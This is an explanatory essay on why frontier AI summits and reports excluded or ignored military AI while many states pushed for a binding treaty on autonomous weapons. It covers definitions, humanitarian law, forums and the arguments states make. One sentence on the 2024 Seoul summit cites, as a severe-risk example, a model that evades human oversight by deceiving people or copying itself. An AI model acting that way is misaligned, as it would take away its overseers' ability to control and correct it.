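# Why frontier AI summits left out military AI while most states sought rules on autonomous weapons

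## Autonomous weapons, frontier AI and the forums that deal with each

An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Governments use "frontier AI" to mean the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, read documents and answer questions on almost any subject. Both raise the worry that people will lose control of what machines do, but governments discuss them in different places. Most discussion of autonomous weapons has stayed with diplomats and military lawyers in Geneva, who have worked on the subject for more than a decade. Since November 2023, heads of government, ministers and company executives have met at a series of summits that began with frontier AI and later covered AI more broadly, but kept its military uses off the main agenda. Here, "military exclusion" means this practice and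 the same practice in AI reports, laws and UN bodies, whether military uses are explicitly excluded or simply not mentioned.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on who selects the target and has little to do with how intelligent the machine is. An attack involves identifying possible targets, selecting one and engaging it (applying force to it). A missile that steers itself towards a ship is not an autonomous weapon if the crew that launched the missile chose the ship. Self-navigation alone also does not make a weapon autonomous under the definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the laws of war.

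After an autonomous weapon is activated, its sensors measure heat, shape, movement or radio signals, and its software compares the readings with a "target profile", a general description of a type of target such as a tank. A match sets off the strike. Davison, in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, an explainer for the ICRC, points out that this means the target itself triggers the weapon. The user does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or where or when.

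One example is the Harpy, a loitering munition made by the Israeli company IAI. It circles over an area until it finds something to attack, and its crew can launch it without knowing where any target is. The international lawyer Aurel Sari writes in *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026) that the Harpy searches for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives on a match. If the radar goes silent, the Harpy breaks off the attack. People decided beforehand that hostile radars are lawful targets, compiled the library and set how close a match must be, but the munition selects the particular radar to attack.

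By contrast, the operator of a remotely piloted drone sits at a distant base, watches a video feed, chooses a vehicle and fires. The aircraft may be far more advanced than a Harpy, but a person has selected the target. Such drones could also become autonomous weapons, since Davison notes that armed forces are interested in enabling them to apply force on their own.

A decision support system is software that analyses data or proposes targets while a person formally decides. For example, a program might sift intelligence and mark a building as a probable command post for an officer to approve or reject. The ICRC does not include such tools in its definition of an autonomous weapon. The software still counts as decision support even if the officer approves every suggestion within seconds and with little thought.

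States in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has led the Geneva talks since 2017, have argued for years over the exact definition of what are officially called lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) describe two disputes in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. The first was over the word "lethal", which appears in the group's mandate. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep it. Most states wanted to drop it because death is an effect of using a weapon and the word could create a loophole for systems that injure people or destroy objects. The second dispute was over "identify". India, Japan and Singapore wanted to include the verb, partly to exclude guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom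 thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that a further condition would narrow the category. Bruun and colleagues see both disputes as disagreements over which weapons a future agreement would cover.

On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a working description by consensus. It covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, "in a way that results in loss of life", without intervention by the person operating it. The description therefore retains lethality as a criterion. According to a United Nations transcript of the session, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that the test is what a system can do, not the purpose for which engineers designed it. A weapon that can kill thus falls within the description even if its users aim it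 only at equipment.

In EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari objects that the new wording, "operating together", is looser than that of the earlier drafts, which required functional integration. In a modern network, a sensor may spot a target, a separate program may confirm it and another device may fire, and the combination may change from hour to hour. Read literally, the new wording could cover sensors and analytical software merely because they can supply data to an autonomous weapon. Under that reading, some tools that now count as decision support would become parts of a weapon.

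### Frontier AI and the narrower software in weapons

The standard definition of frontier AI comes from *AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, which hosted the first summit. It covers highly capable general-purpose models that do a wide variety of tasks and equal or surpass the most advanced models of the day. "Frontier" is relative, so a model at the frontier in 2023 is well behind it now. Narrow AI performs a single task or a small set of them, and what it learns does not transfer to other work.

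No definition of an autonomous weapon requires AI, let alone frontier AI. The ICRC counts landmines as crude autonomous weapons because a footstep or a passing vehicle sets them off with no further human choice. Its other examples are close-in systems that shoot down incoming missiles, active protection systems, sensor-fused munitions and some loitering munitions.

Most of these weapons use narrow software because their job is narrow. The Harpy has to compare a radar signal with a library. The SPICE-250, a guided weapon from the Israeli firm Rafael, has a harder task in its automatic recognition mode, where it learns the features of a type of target before the strike and matches them with what its camera sees. But that is still a single task, and a general-purpose model would add little. There is also a legal reason to prefer narrow software. The ICRC says that using a weapon whose output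 its user cannot understand, predict or explain amounts to firing blind, and large general-purpose models are hard to predict.

Such models fit more naturally into decision support, because much of that work is reading and summarising reports. According to SIPRI's summary of the yearbook chapter, policymakers have lately given decision support more attention, mainly because of its reported uses in Gaza and Ukraine. The usual definitions of an autonomous weapon do not cover it.

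### Three duties in the law of war

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, binds people and states whatever weapon they use. The debate over autonomous weapons centers on three of its duties, all named in the GGE on LAWS's draft, *Rolling text* (2025).

Under the principle of distinction, the parties to a conflict must tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and may attack only combatants and military objects. Soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight may not be attacked either. Whether a person or object is a lawful target can change quickly. A warship is a military objective by its nature, but a school becomes one only if soldiers use it for military purposes, and it may stop being one when they leave.

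Proportionality forbids an attack when its planners expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage they foresee. There is no formula for this comparison, and the result depends on the circumstances. Attacking a tank may be lawful when it is in a field but unlawful when it is beside a crowded clinic.

The duty of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and to choose means and methods that spare civilians. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) divides the checking into four tasks: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, classifying the target under the law, and confirming that the particular object is the one that fits the classification.

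With a remotely piloted drone, a person can finish all four tasks before firing. With an autonomous weapon, the last task comes after activation, when no person is choosing, and lawyers disagree about the legal consequences. The ICRC holds that the attack begins at activation, so the commander must be satisfied at that moment that every strike the weapon could make will be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. That is feasible only under tight limits on targets, territory and time. Sari replies that nobody can verify a target that the weapon has not yet found. A commander may know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or a civilian vehicle. The machine must therefore do some of the checking, and Sari finds nothing in the law that forbids this, provided the operator can anticipate how the machine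 will do it and account for it afterwards.

Proportionality judgements are harder to delegate to a weapon. Sari accepts that current systems cannot make them, so a weapon would have to return control to a person or break off the attack whenever civilians or their property were at risk. For a munition searching for warships on an empty sea, the two positions lead to much the same result. They differ on weapons that would search for vehicles or people in a town, where the demand for new rules is strongest.

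### Who meets, and what they can decide

Four sets of meetings deal with these subjects. The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, and the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) works under it. All UN member states sit in the General Assembly, whose First Committee handles disarmament. The Netherlands and South Korea started REAIM, the summit series on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, in 2023. REAIM covers all military uses of AI, and UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, calls autonomous weapons an "important yet narrow" part of these.

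| Forum | Who takes part | How it decides | Can its results bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits (Bletchley Park 2023, Seoul 2024, Paris 2025, New Delhi 2026) | Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups, by the host's invitation | Each government chooses whether to sign the closing declaration | No |
| CCW and its GGE | 128 states parties; other states, the ICRC and campaign groups attend as observers | Consensus | A new protocol would bind the states that join it; GGE reports do not bind |
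| General Assembly and First Committee | All 193 UN member states | Majority vote | Disarmament resolutions do not bind, though the Assembly can open treaty talks |
| REAIM | Governments, with companies, academics and civil society | Each government chooses whether to endorse the closing document | No |

Invitations matter because the host of an AI summit chooses who attends. The British government limited Bletchley to about 100 participants to keep the discussion focused, and France did not invite Russia to Paris. Every member of the UN General Assembly, by contrast, is entitled to a seat and a vote.

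A text passes by consensus when no participant formally objects, so a single state can block it. In Geneva, the GGE's draft opened with the understanding that no part of it was agreed until the whole text was. A delegation could therefore accept a paragraph for two years and reopen it in the final week. In the transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Austria's delegate said that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had gone from the report. Russia's delegate welcomed the report and saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions.

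At the review conference in November 2026, the parties could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Most states favoured a binding agreement. States that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant, according to the AFP report *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

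Under majority voting, the same objectors are outvoted. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions; Russia, the United States and Israel voted against. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported 163 votes in favour of a resolution in the First Committee the following October. But in the 2025 text the Assembly only "calls upon" the CCW's parties to finish their work with a view to future negotiations, so the states that voted against it did not have to change anything they were doing.

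A declaration or resolution states what governments intend or urge. It can shape expectations, and governments are selective about what they sign. The United Kingdom and the United States both declined to sign the Paris declaration, which 62 states accepted. A government that breaks such a promise faces political consequences at most. A treaty, or a protocol to one, creates legal obligations, but only for states that consent to it. The CCW has produced such rules before, including a 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, adopted before those weapons were widely used.

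The GGE's mandate was to produce elements of an "instrument, without prejudging its nature". This left open whether the instrument would be a treaty, so supporters and opponents of one could work on the same text. Before the group adopted its report, Türkiye stated for the record that the elements created no new legal obligations and should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

Heads of government attended the meetings on frontier AI, but those meetings can produce only non-binding commitments. Autonomous weapons went to a forum that can make binding law, but diplomats and experts do the work there, and any party, including those that build the weapons, can block the result. Why did frontier AI get leaders' summits while autonomous weapons stayed in expert talks?

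## What the summits and their reports left out

The agenda is part of the explanation. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, the British government published a paper on what the meeting would cover, and it did not mention military use. It listed other subjects without saying that weapons were off limits. Scientists, diplomats and European lawmakers later wrote explicit exclusions. This difference is easy to miss because campaigners have described the 2023 omission as if it were a ban.

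### The agenda for Bletchley

The UK government asked participants to concentrate on two kinds of risk. The first was misuse, in which a "bad actor" might use a new model to help with a biological attack or a cyberattack, to develop dangerous technologies or to interfere with critical systems. The second was loss of control, in which people might fail to keep advanced systems in line with their values and intentions.

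An army's intended use of AI does not clearly count as either misuse or loss of control. The government wrote that it wanted to combat misuse "by non-state actors". A hostile state could presumably count as a bad actor too, but it is hard to imagine any participating government putting its own targeting software in that category. Loss of control is also a poor fit, because much of the worry about autonomous weapons concerns machines that, like the Harpy, work as designed. Treaty supporters also talk about human control, but they mean control over the use of force, whereas at Bletchley the phrase meant control over the AI system itself.

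The paper's definitions were broad enough to cover military AI. The British government defined AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, including physical harm to individuals, nations or the whole world. The focus on frontier AI did not rule out the narrow software found in most autonomous weapons either. The paper included some narrow systems with dangerous capabilities because the government could not know how general the riskiest future systems would be. The omission of military use therefore reflected the government's priorities.

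The government did name some harms it was leaving to others: misinformation, bias and discrimination, and mass automation. It thought existing international processes and national governments could deal with these best, and it listed work at the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. None of these is a weapons forum. The list omits the Geneva talks and REAIM, which had held its first summit that February. The government did not say in the paper where it wanted to discuss autonomous weapons.

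### What the participants signed and discussed

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). The risks they addressed were misuse and loss of control, and they were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and AI that amplifies disinformation. They also listed parts of daily life where AI is already used, including housing, transport, health and justice. Neither list includes defence, and the words "military" and "weapon" do not appear in the declaration. The closest reference to the subject is the hope, in the opening sentence, that AI can enhance peace.

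All the governments present accepted a text with nothing in it about weapons, but indifference is an unlikely explanation given which governments they were. Nigeria and the Philippines had joined a dozen other states less than six months earlier in submitting a draft protocol on autonomous weapons to the GGE, as Bruun and colleagues record. Russia did not attend, but China, Israel and the United States did, as did Ukraine, which was fighting a war with drones.

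None of the eight roundtables on the first day of the 2023 AI Safety Summit had military use as its subject. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) gives the chairs' summaries. Four sessions dealt with the risks from misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and the integration of AI into society. The other four dealt with what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do.

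Two of the sessions came close to discussing military AI. In the session on misuse, chaired by Canada's industry minister, participants discussed models that make it slightly easier for less sophisticated attackers to mount cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons. In the session on loss of control, chaired by Singapore's communications minister, participants concluded that people should not hand some decisions to an AI system. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons say much the same about decisions to kill. But the chair's summary links the point to society's overreliance on AI and gives no military example.

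The session on society also shows that the agenda was less strict than the scope paper suggested. The government had openly left discrimination and disinformation to other forums, yet participants spent a roundtable on AI's effects on democracy, equality and human rights. No session covered military use, even though the government had not assigned it to another forum.

Military AI did come up at the Bletchley Park summit, however. The closest thing to an official account is the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), which the UK Government issued as host. It reports that military use "was not the main subject of discussion on either day" but that participants noted it as a further risk, and that Britain and other countries welcomed the REAIM summit of February 2023. These remarks take up two sentences in a passage on current harms that also covers crime, false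 narratives and bias. Britain thus treated military AI as a current problem and pointed to another forum for it, even though armed forces can also use frontier models.

The same document gives no sign that the participants meant to return to the subject. They left eight more ambitious ideas for future meetings, including safety tests that a model would have to pass before release, government testing during training, and an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. The list also includes election interference and open-source models, but not weapons.

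### Whether anyone ruled the subject out

A month after the summit, Peter Burt of the campaign group Drone Wars UK said it was "telling" that the meeting had "explicitly ruled out" discussion of military applications. This is the strongest version of the charge, but in the remarks printed in Computer Weekly's *Lords committee urges caution on UK use of autonomous weapons*, Burt named no minister or official who had said this. The scope paper, the declaration and the roundtable summaries contain no such ruling, and the chair's summary records that the subject came up. Someone in government may have told campaigners privately that weapons would not be discussed, but the summit's own papers do not support the word "explicitly".

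Members of the House of Lords described the same gap more carefully. Their committee on AI in weapon systems, which reported on 1 December 2023, called the summit a welcome initiative that "did not cover defence". Holmes, in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report*, told the Lords that Bletchley had been a great success although it "did not involve defence". Baroness Hodgson, who had sat on the committee, said in April 2024 that she understood weapon systems had not been part of the conversation and hoped they would be at future summits (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report*, 2024). The committee's description is fair, but Hodgson's is slightly too strong given the two sentences in the chair's summary.

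In August 2023 the MP Darren Jones predicted in *UK summit is first step on long road to global AI safety* that the military side of AI would be off the agenda if China attended (Jones, 2023). China did attend and the summit left out military AI, as he predicted, but his prediction is not evidence that anyone decided to exclude it.

The UK government set out its view of the proper forum only afterwards, in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), which the defence secretary presented that February. The Lords committee had urged ministers to apply the Bletchley principles to defence. Ministers answered that the principles were already "well aligned" with the Ministry of Defence's own approach, and promised to look at ways of applying them more explicitly when they next revised their policy. They considered the GGE the most appropriate forum for negotiations on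 autonomous weapons, and also cited their work in REAIM. The ministry would continue working with Britain's new AI Safety Institute to understand the threats that frontier AI might pose, but the response does not offer the institute a role in checking the ministry's own systems.

Diplomats were discussing military AI elsewhere in the weeks around the Bletchley summit, so a general refusal to discuss the subject does not explain its absence from the summit's agenda. In early November 2023 the First Committee approved a draft resolution asking the UN secretary-general to collect states' views on autonomous weapons. The United States published a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which Bruun and colleagues date to 9 November. Britain itself had convened a Security Council meeting on AI and international peace that year.

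### How the scientists worded it

The Bletchley participants also commissioned a scientific report on advanced AI, which contains the first explicit exclusion. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chaired a group of 75 experts, including a panel that 30 countries, the EU and the UN had nominated. The interim version came out in May 2024, in time for the next summit.

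The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) covers general-purpose AI, where progress had been fastest. It excludes the risks of narrow AI, although it draws on evidence about narrow AI. Armed forces use narrow AI in various ways, including in lethal autonomous weapons. The report leaves these uses outside its scope because "such topics are covered in other fora".

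This reasoning works for the Harpy and similar weapons, but not for a language model that reads intercepted messages and drafts a list of targets. Such a model is general-purpose, so the first part of the reasoning would include it in the report. It also counts as decision support, which the main talks in Geneva do not clearly cover. Yet no section of the report is about military use, though the headings range from fake content and cyber offence to labour markets and copyright. The experts called weapons "a very small subset" of the ways in which militaries apply AI, but they gave a reason only for leaving out weapons and did not address the other uses.

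It is unclear who wanted the sentence, and either the writers or the advisory panel could have proposed it. The writers had full discretion over the content, and Bengio stresses that the British government had agreed to their independence. But he also thanks the panel, whose members were nominated by governments, for helping to shape the scope.

The full edition, published in January 2025, still excluded military AI in almost the same passage. The 2024 edition had explained its focus on general-purpose AI partly by the limited time available for writing. The 2025 edition dropped that reason and cited the speed of progress and how little research existed. It also dropped the remark about "a very small subset", which left autonomous weapons as the only example of military AI. It added that nobody had yet decided the scope of future reports, so a later edition might cover the subject.

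In the next edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) instead narrowed their work to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They list bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as topics removed since the previous year. Weapons are not on that list because the earlier editions had never covered them. The statement of scope no longer includes the sentence about other forums, and neither it nor the table of contents mentions military use.

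States do appear in the 2026 report in one role. Bengio and colleagues write that criminal groups and "state-associated attackers" already use general-purpose AI in cyber operations. They also warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. Research on this bias is relevant to military decision support, where an officer may have only seconds to approve a target. In the summary, however, they don't make that connection and discuss the bias as a threat to people's ability to make informed choices, alongside AI companion apps.

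For the broader effects of AI, Bengio and colleagues refer readers to other assessments, including the UN's new scientific panel. But the panel's mandate covers only non-military uses of AI.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The emphasis on malicious actors grew stronger at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where weapons were on the agenda as something AI might help such actors obtain. According to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for when a model poses "severe risks". Their examples were a model that helps malicious actors acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, and a model that can evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself.

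Defense Priorities, an American foreign policy think tank, complained the next month that those attending had ignored "the elephant in the room", which was how to regulate military applications. It pointed to Israel's Lavender program, which reportedly identified targets in Gaza. It did not claim that the hosts had forbidden the topic. South Korea, which co-hosted the meeting with Britain, took up military AI under a separate agenda within four months, when it hosted the second REAIM summit that September.

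The AI Action Summit in Paris did address weapons. On 11 February 2025, governments there adopted the *Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI enabled Weapon Systems*, which was separate from the general declaration that Britain and the United States declined to sign. The separation kept weapons a side issue. Governments could take a position on weapons without making the general declaration depend on it, and others could sign the general declaration and ignore the one on weapons.

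The way other institutions classify these texts shows that the line between civilian and military AI has blurred. Bruun and colleagues discuss the Paris summit in their section on civilian AI. They also note that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, mentioned the weapons declaration in his June 2025 report on military AI. The same report refers to the Bletchley Declaration, which does not mention military AI.

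When the series reached New Delhi in 2026 as the AI Impact Summit, its agenda had widened well beyond the two risks of 2023, but towards development. Britain and India planned to showcase the 2026 scientific report there. In a foreword to the report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw tied AI safety to inclusion and institutional readiness and asked for fair access to computing power and data, but did not mention defence. A foreword is weaker evidence than a summit declaration, but this one shows how the host wanted the scientists' findings to be used.

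### The same line at the United Nations

Military AI was still excluded when every country had a seat, so invitation lists do not fully explain the exclusion. In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325, which set the terms for two new bodies, and no state called for a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and reports on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society. According to Bruun and colleagues, the mandates of both bodies cover only non-military uses.

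Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the resolution. Yet few governments have done more for a weapons treaty than Costa Rica, which co-sponsored the draft protocol of May 2023 and the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons. In September 2025, weeks after the Assembly adopted the civilian mandate, Costa Rica and Spain were among 42 states that told the GGE they were ready to negotiate a new instrument.

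Costa Rica, a leading supporter of a treaty on autonomous weapons, helped to broker a resolution that keeps weapons out of the UN's main civilian bodies on AI, and did not treat this as incompatible with its campaign in Geneva. That counts against the idea that only the military powers separate civilian AI governance from military AI. But it is limited evidence. A facilitator has to find wording that everybody can accept, so the resolution does not show what Costa Rica would have written alone, and states can let a text pass without a vote even when they are quite reluctant to support it.

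The UN also divides military AI. When the General Assembly asked Guterres in December 2024 to gather views on it, the request excluded lethal autonomous weapons, which already had their own process. Civilian AI has the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, and autonomous weapons have the GGE. The rest of military AI, which includes decision support, has only three days of informal exchanges, which the Assembly scheduled for June 2026 in Geneva. The scientists had also left this topic out of their reasoning.

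### Exemptions in European law

Two European instruments expressly exempt military uses of AI. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 excludes AI systems marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor. But the word "exclusively" limits the exemption. A company that sells the same system to hospitals and a defence ministry must still comply with the Act, and if an army passes a battlefield system on to the police, the Act applies to police use of it.

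The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3(4) reads: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The negotiators had little choice, because the organisation's 1949 statute excludes national defence from its remit. Britain's Bletchley scope paper had named the Council as one of the bodies for dealing with wider harms, but the statute meant it could not have dealt with military ones.

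A defence ministry can rely on Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act to show that it need not meet the Act's requirements. The Bletchley Declaration is not a law and does not mention military AI, so nobody can rely on it in this way, and nothing in it would stop the next host from putting military AI on the agenda. The table below separates the texts that explicitly exclude military use from those that omit it without comment.

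| Text | What it contains on military use | Express exclusion or silence |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley scope paper, October 2023 | Nothing | Silence |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Nothing | Silence |
| Bletchley roundtable summaries, November 2023 | Nothing | Silence |
| Bletchley chair's summary, November 2023 | Two sentences: a further risk, with a welcome for REAIM | Neither; a brief mention |
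| Interim scientific report, May 2024 | Autonomous weapons belong to other forums | Express for narrow military AI; no section on military use of general-purpose AI |
| Seoul summit, May 2024 | No discussion, according to Defense Priorities | Silence |
| Full scientific report, January 2025 | Almost the same wording as in 2024 | Express for narrow military AI |
| Paris declaration on weapons, February 2025 | Human control of AI-enabled weapons | Neither; covered in a separate text |
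| Scientific report, February 2026 | Nothing in the statement of scope | Silence in the scope |
| General Assembly Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | Non-military mandate for the panel and the Global Dialogue | Express |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Exempts systems for exclusively military, defence or national security purposes | Express |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Leaves out national defence | Express |

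## The demand for a binding treaty and the reasons its supporters give

In 2025, Costa Rica helped to keep weapons outside the remit of the UN's civilian AI bodies. Two years earlier, it had hosted a conference at which its region asked for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Delegates from 29 Latin American and Caribbean states met near San José on 23 and 24 February 2023, according to Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward*. It was the region's first intergovernmental meeting on the subject, according to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*.

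In the Belén Communiqué, the delegates backed the "urgent negotiation of a legally binding international instrument" with prohibitions and regulations. They wanted it to guarantee "meaningful human control". Treaty supporters use that phrase for the human judgement and power to intervene that they think any use of force requires. The delegates did not say which weapons they would ban or in which forum the treaty should be negotiated.

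### Who has asked for a treaty

Blocs of states had already made the same demand in Geneva. *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2021), by the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic and Human Rights Watch, records a call for a treaty by the Non-Aligned Movement, a large grouping of mostly developing countries. Venezuela delivered the statement, which was based on the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution. The African Group made its own call in 2021. After Belén, states took the demand to regional meetings, some attended by heads of government.

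| Statement | Who issued it | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| African Group statement to the GGE, 2021 | The African Group of States on Disarmament | A binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations that ensures meaningful human control |
| Belén Communiqué, February 2023 | Delegates of Latin American and Caribbean states | Urgent negotiation of a binding instrument on "autonomy in weapons systems" |
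| Ibero-American communiqué, March 2023 | Heads of state and government of 22 countries, including Spain and Portugal | Nearly the same text, with human rights law added |
| CARICOM declaration, September 2023 | The states of the Caribbean Community | "Urgent pursuit" of a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations |
| Freetown Communiqué, April 2024 | Representatives of the member states of ECOWAS, the West African economic bloc | Urgent negotiation of a binding instrument, and work towards a common regional position |

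CARICOM (2023) announced that the Caribbean states had adopted their declaration at a two-day conference in Port of Spain. Belize said there that it was ready to support a regional position, according to InDepthNews' *Caribbean moving against killer robots*. The Organization of American States and two Central American bodies also adopted texts on the subject in 2023, and a Red Cross official welcomed them in the ICRC's *Regulating autonomous weapons*.

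These statements differ in how firmly they commit anyone. At Belén the delegates only acknowledged "the need for further actions". The ECOWAS Member States' *Communiqué of the Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspects* (2024) goes further, since the representatives "commit" to supporting negotiations, but it does not list the countries they spoke for. Sierra Leone, the host, later described the communiqué as the agreed position of ECOWAS states on the need for a treaty. That description is fair, but on everything else the representatives endorsed only a "process of working towards" a common position, so West Africa has not yet agreed on what the treaty should ban.

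Pakistan has also pressed on its own for a treaty. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a working paper that Pakistan submitted to the GGE in 2023, and in 2024 Pakistan proposed detailed prohibitions and restrictions. Pakistan has nuclear weapons and a large army, so the demand does not come only from countries that could never build autonomous weapons.

By May 2024 Fiji counted 109 states in favour of a binding instrument. A smaller group of 42 states declared itself ready to negotiate in September 2025, and it had grown to 46 by November, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?*. Brazil and other states' *Working paper* (2025) lists the group's members, which include Pakistan, Sierra Leone and Costa Rica as well as arms producers such as France, Germany and Sweden. But these states offered only to negotiate "an instrument", so the 46 should not be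 counted as supporters of a binding one.

### Why they want one

The fullest record of the supporters' reasons is the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), in which Secretary-General Guterres published replies from governments. Many begin with accountability. When a soldier shoots a civilian, investigators can ask who fired and who gave the order. Serbia described a "clear chain of command responsibility" running from the person who decides to the person who pulls the trigger, and said that autonomous weapons have no comparable chain. Fiji pointed out that operators do not directly control when, where or against whom such a weapon applies force. Costa Rica feared that confusion about who is responsible could "facilitate impunity".

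Canada replied that commanders answer for all force used under their command, whether a subordinate or a machine applies it. No treaty supporter rejects that principle, but guilt is hard to prove. A criminal conviction usually requires proof that the accused intended or knew of the unlawful act. A commander who launched a weapon without knowing what it would hit can often deny both, and so can the programmer. Canada itself opposes fully autonomous weapons partly because responsibility would be "difficult to trace".

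Supporters also object on grounds of human dignity, and this objection would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. Costa Rica told the United Nations that delegating decisions about life and death "reduces human beings to mere data points". The Philippines said its position "transcends legal considerations" and rests on the inviolability of dignity. Egypt said that even if engineers could program an algorithm to work out what is legal, "it can never be programmed to determine what is ethical". Guterres called the autonomous targeting of people "a moral line that must not be crossed".

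Not every government accepts that this calls for new law. Several told Guterres that properly applying international humanitarian law was the best answer to ethical concerns. The ethical objection could also apply to older weapons, since killing people with an artillery shell shows them no more respect than killing them with a drone. Supporters answer that a person decided to fire the shell at that place, and could have decided otherwise on seeing who was there.

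Supporters also make a more practical argument, that autonomous weapons may attack people by mistake. A sensor can measure a person's heat, outline or movement, but legal protection depends on the person's actions and condition. Body temperature, for example, doesn't show whether a fighter is surrendering. Mexico would therefore ban weapons that cannot tell active combatants from those out of action, and weapons with no way to cancel an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not military.

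Bias could make the errors fall on some groups more than others. Fiji cited evidence that software used in policing and criminal sentencing disproportionately affects marginalised people, and expected weapons that rely on sensor data to do the same. The analogy is reasonable, but the evidence does not come from weapons. Some governments expect autonomous weapons to make fewer errors, because machines do not get tired or frightened and may strike more precisely. The Philippines, a leading treaty supporter, accepts that AI can improve precision in functions such as navigation and guidance. If the technology improves enough, the argument from error will weaken, which is one reason supporters do not rely on it alone.

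They also expect these weapons to make it easier for the states that own them to attack. Pakistan told the United Nations that weapons which spare their users casualties "lend themselves to an increased propensity of use". Serbia, which NATO bombed in 1999, gave a similar reason. Remotely piloted drones already keep crews out of danger, so autonomy adds less here than supporters suggest. It does add speed, and it adds scale because each aircraft no longer needs its own operator. Pakistan warned that fighting at machine speed leaves no time to defuse a crisis in regions with "a history of accidental launch incidents". It presumably had in mind March 2022, when India fired a missile into Pakistan by mistake.

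Governments in the Caribbean and West Africa emphasized armed groups more than rival armies. The CARICOM declaration stresses the risk that the weapons will reach criminals and terrorists, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference*. In Freetown, representatives of ECOWAS Member States said that autonomous weapons might become "increasingly easy to replicate" and recalled how weak controls on the arms trade had worsened conflict in their region. Costa Rica described a more specific scenario, in which traffickers use the weapons to guard drug shipments, hold territory and attack the police.

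Supporters want a treaty to place obligations on the states where autonomous weapons come from, which would help keep the weapons from groups such as drug cartels. The first version of their draft protocol would have required governments to guard against theft, hacking and diversion to terrorist groups. Argentina has asked states to extend export controls to software and other intangible technology. Sceptics may reasonably ask what a treaty would achieve, since it would not bind a cartel. These measures would do more to keep advanced military systems from such a group than to stop it building its own weapons from commercial parts.

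Finally, many of these countries fear that autonomous weapons will widen the gap between strong and weak militaries. Argentina spoke of broader "technological disparities" and Pakistan of costly arms races that others would feel compelled to join. Egypt blamed the slow progress in Geneva on the "misguided belief by some States" that they could keep "an absolute dominance or advantage" in the field. The fear of a wider gap is in tension with the fear about armed groups, because weapons that are cheap and easy to copy could help the weak as much as the strong. Both fears can be right about different weapons, since crude armed drones may spread widely while large networked fleets stay with a few powers.

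The same worry about inequality makes supporters wary of some controls. Egypt does not want "discriminatory export controls", and the first draft protocol promised every state access to peaceful uses of AI. Supporters want limits that apply to everyone and a say in writing them. Mexico argued that only treaties ensure "the truly equal participation of all States".

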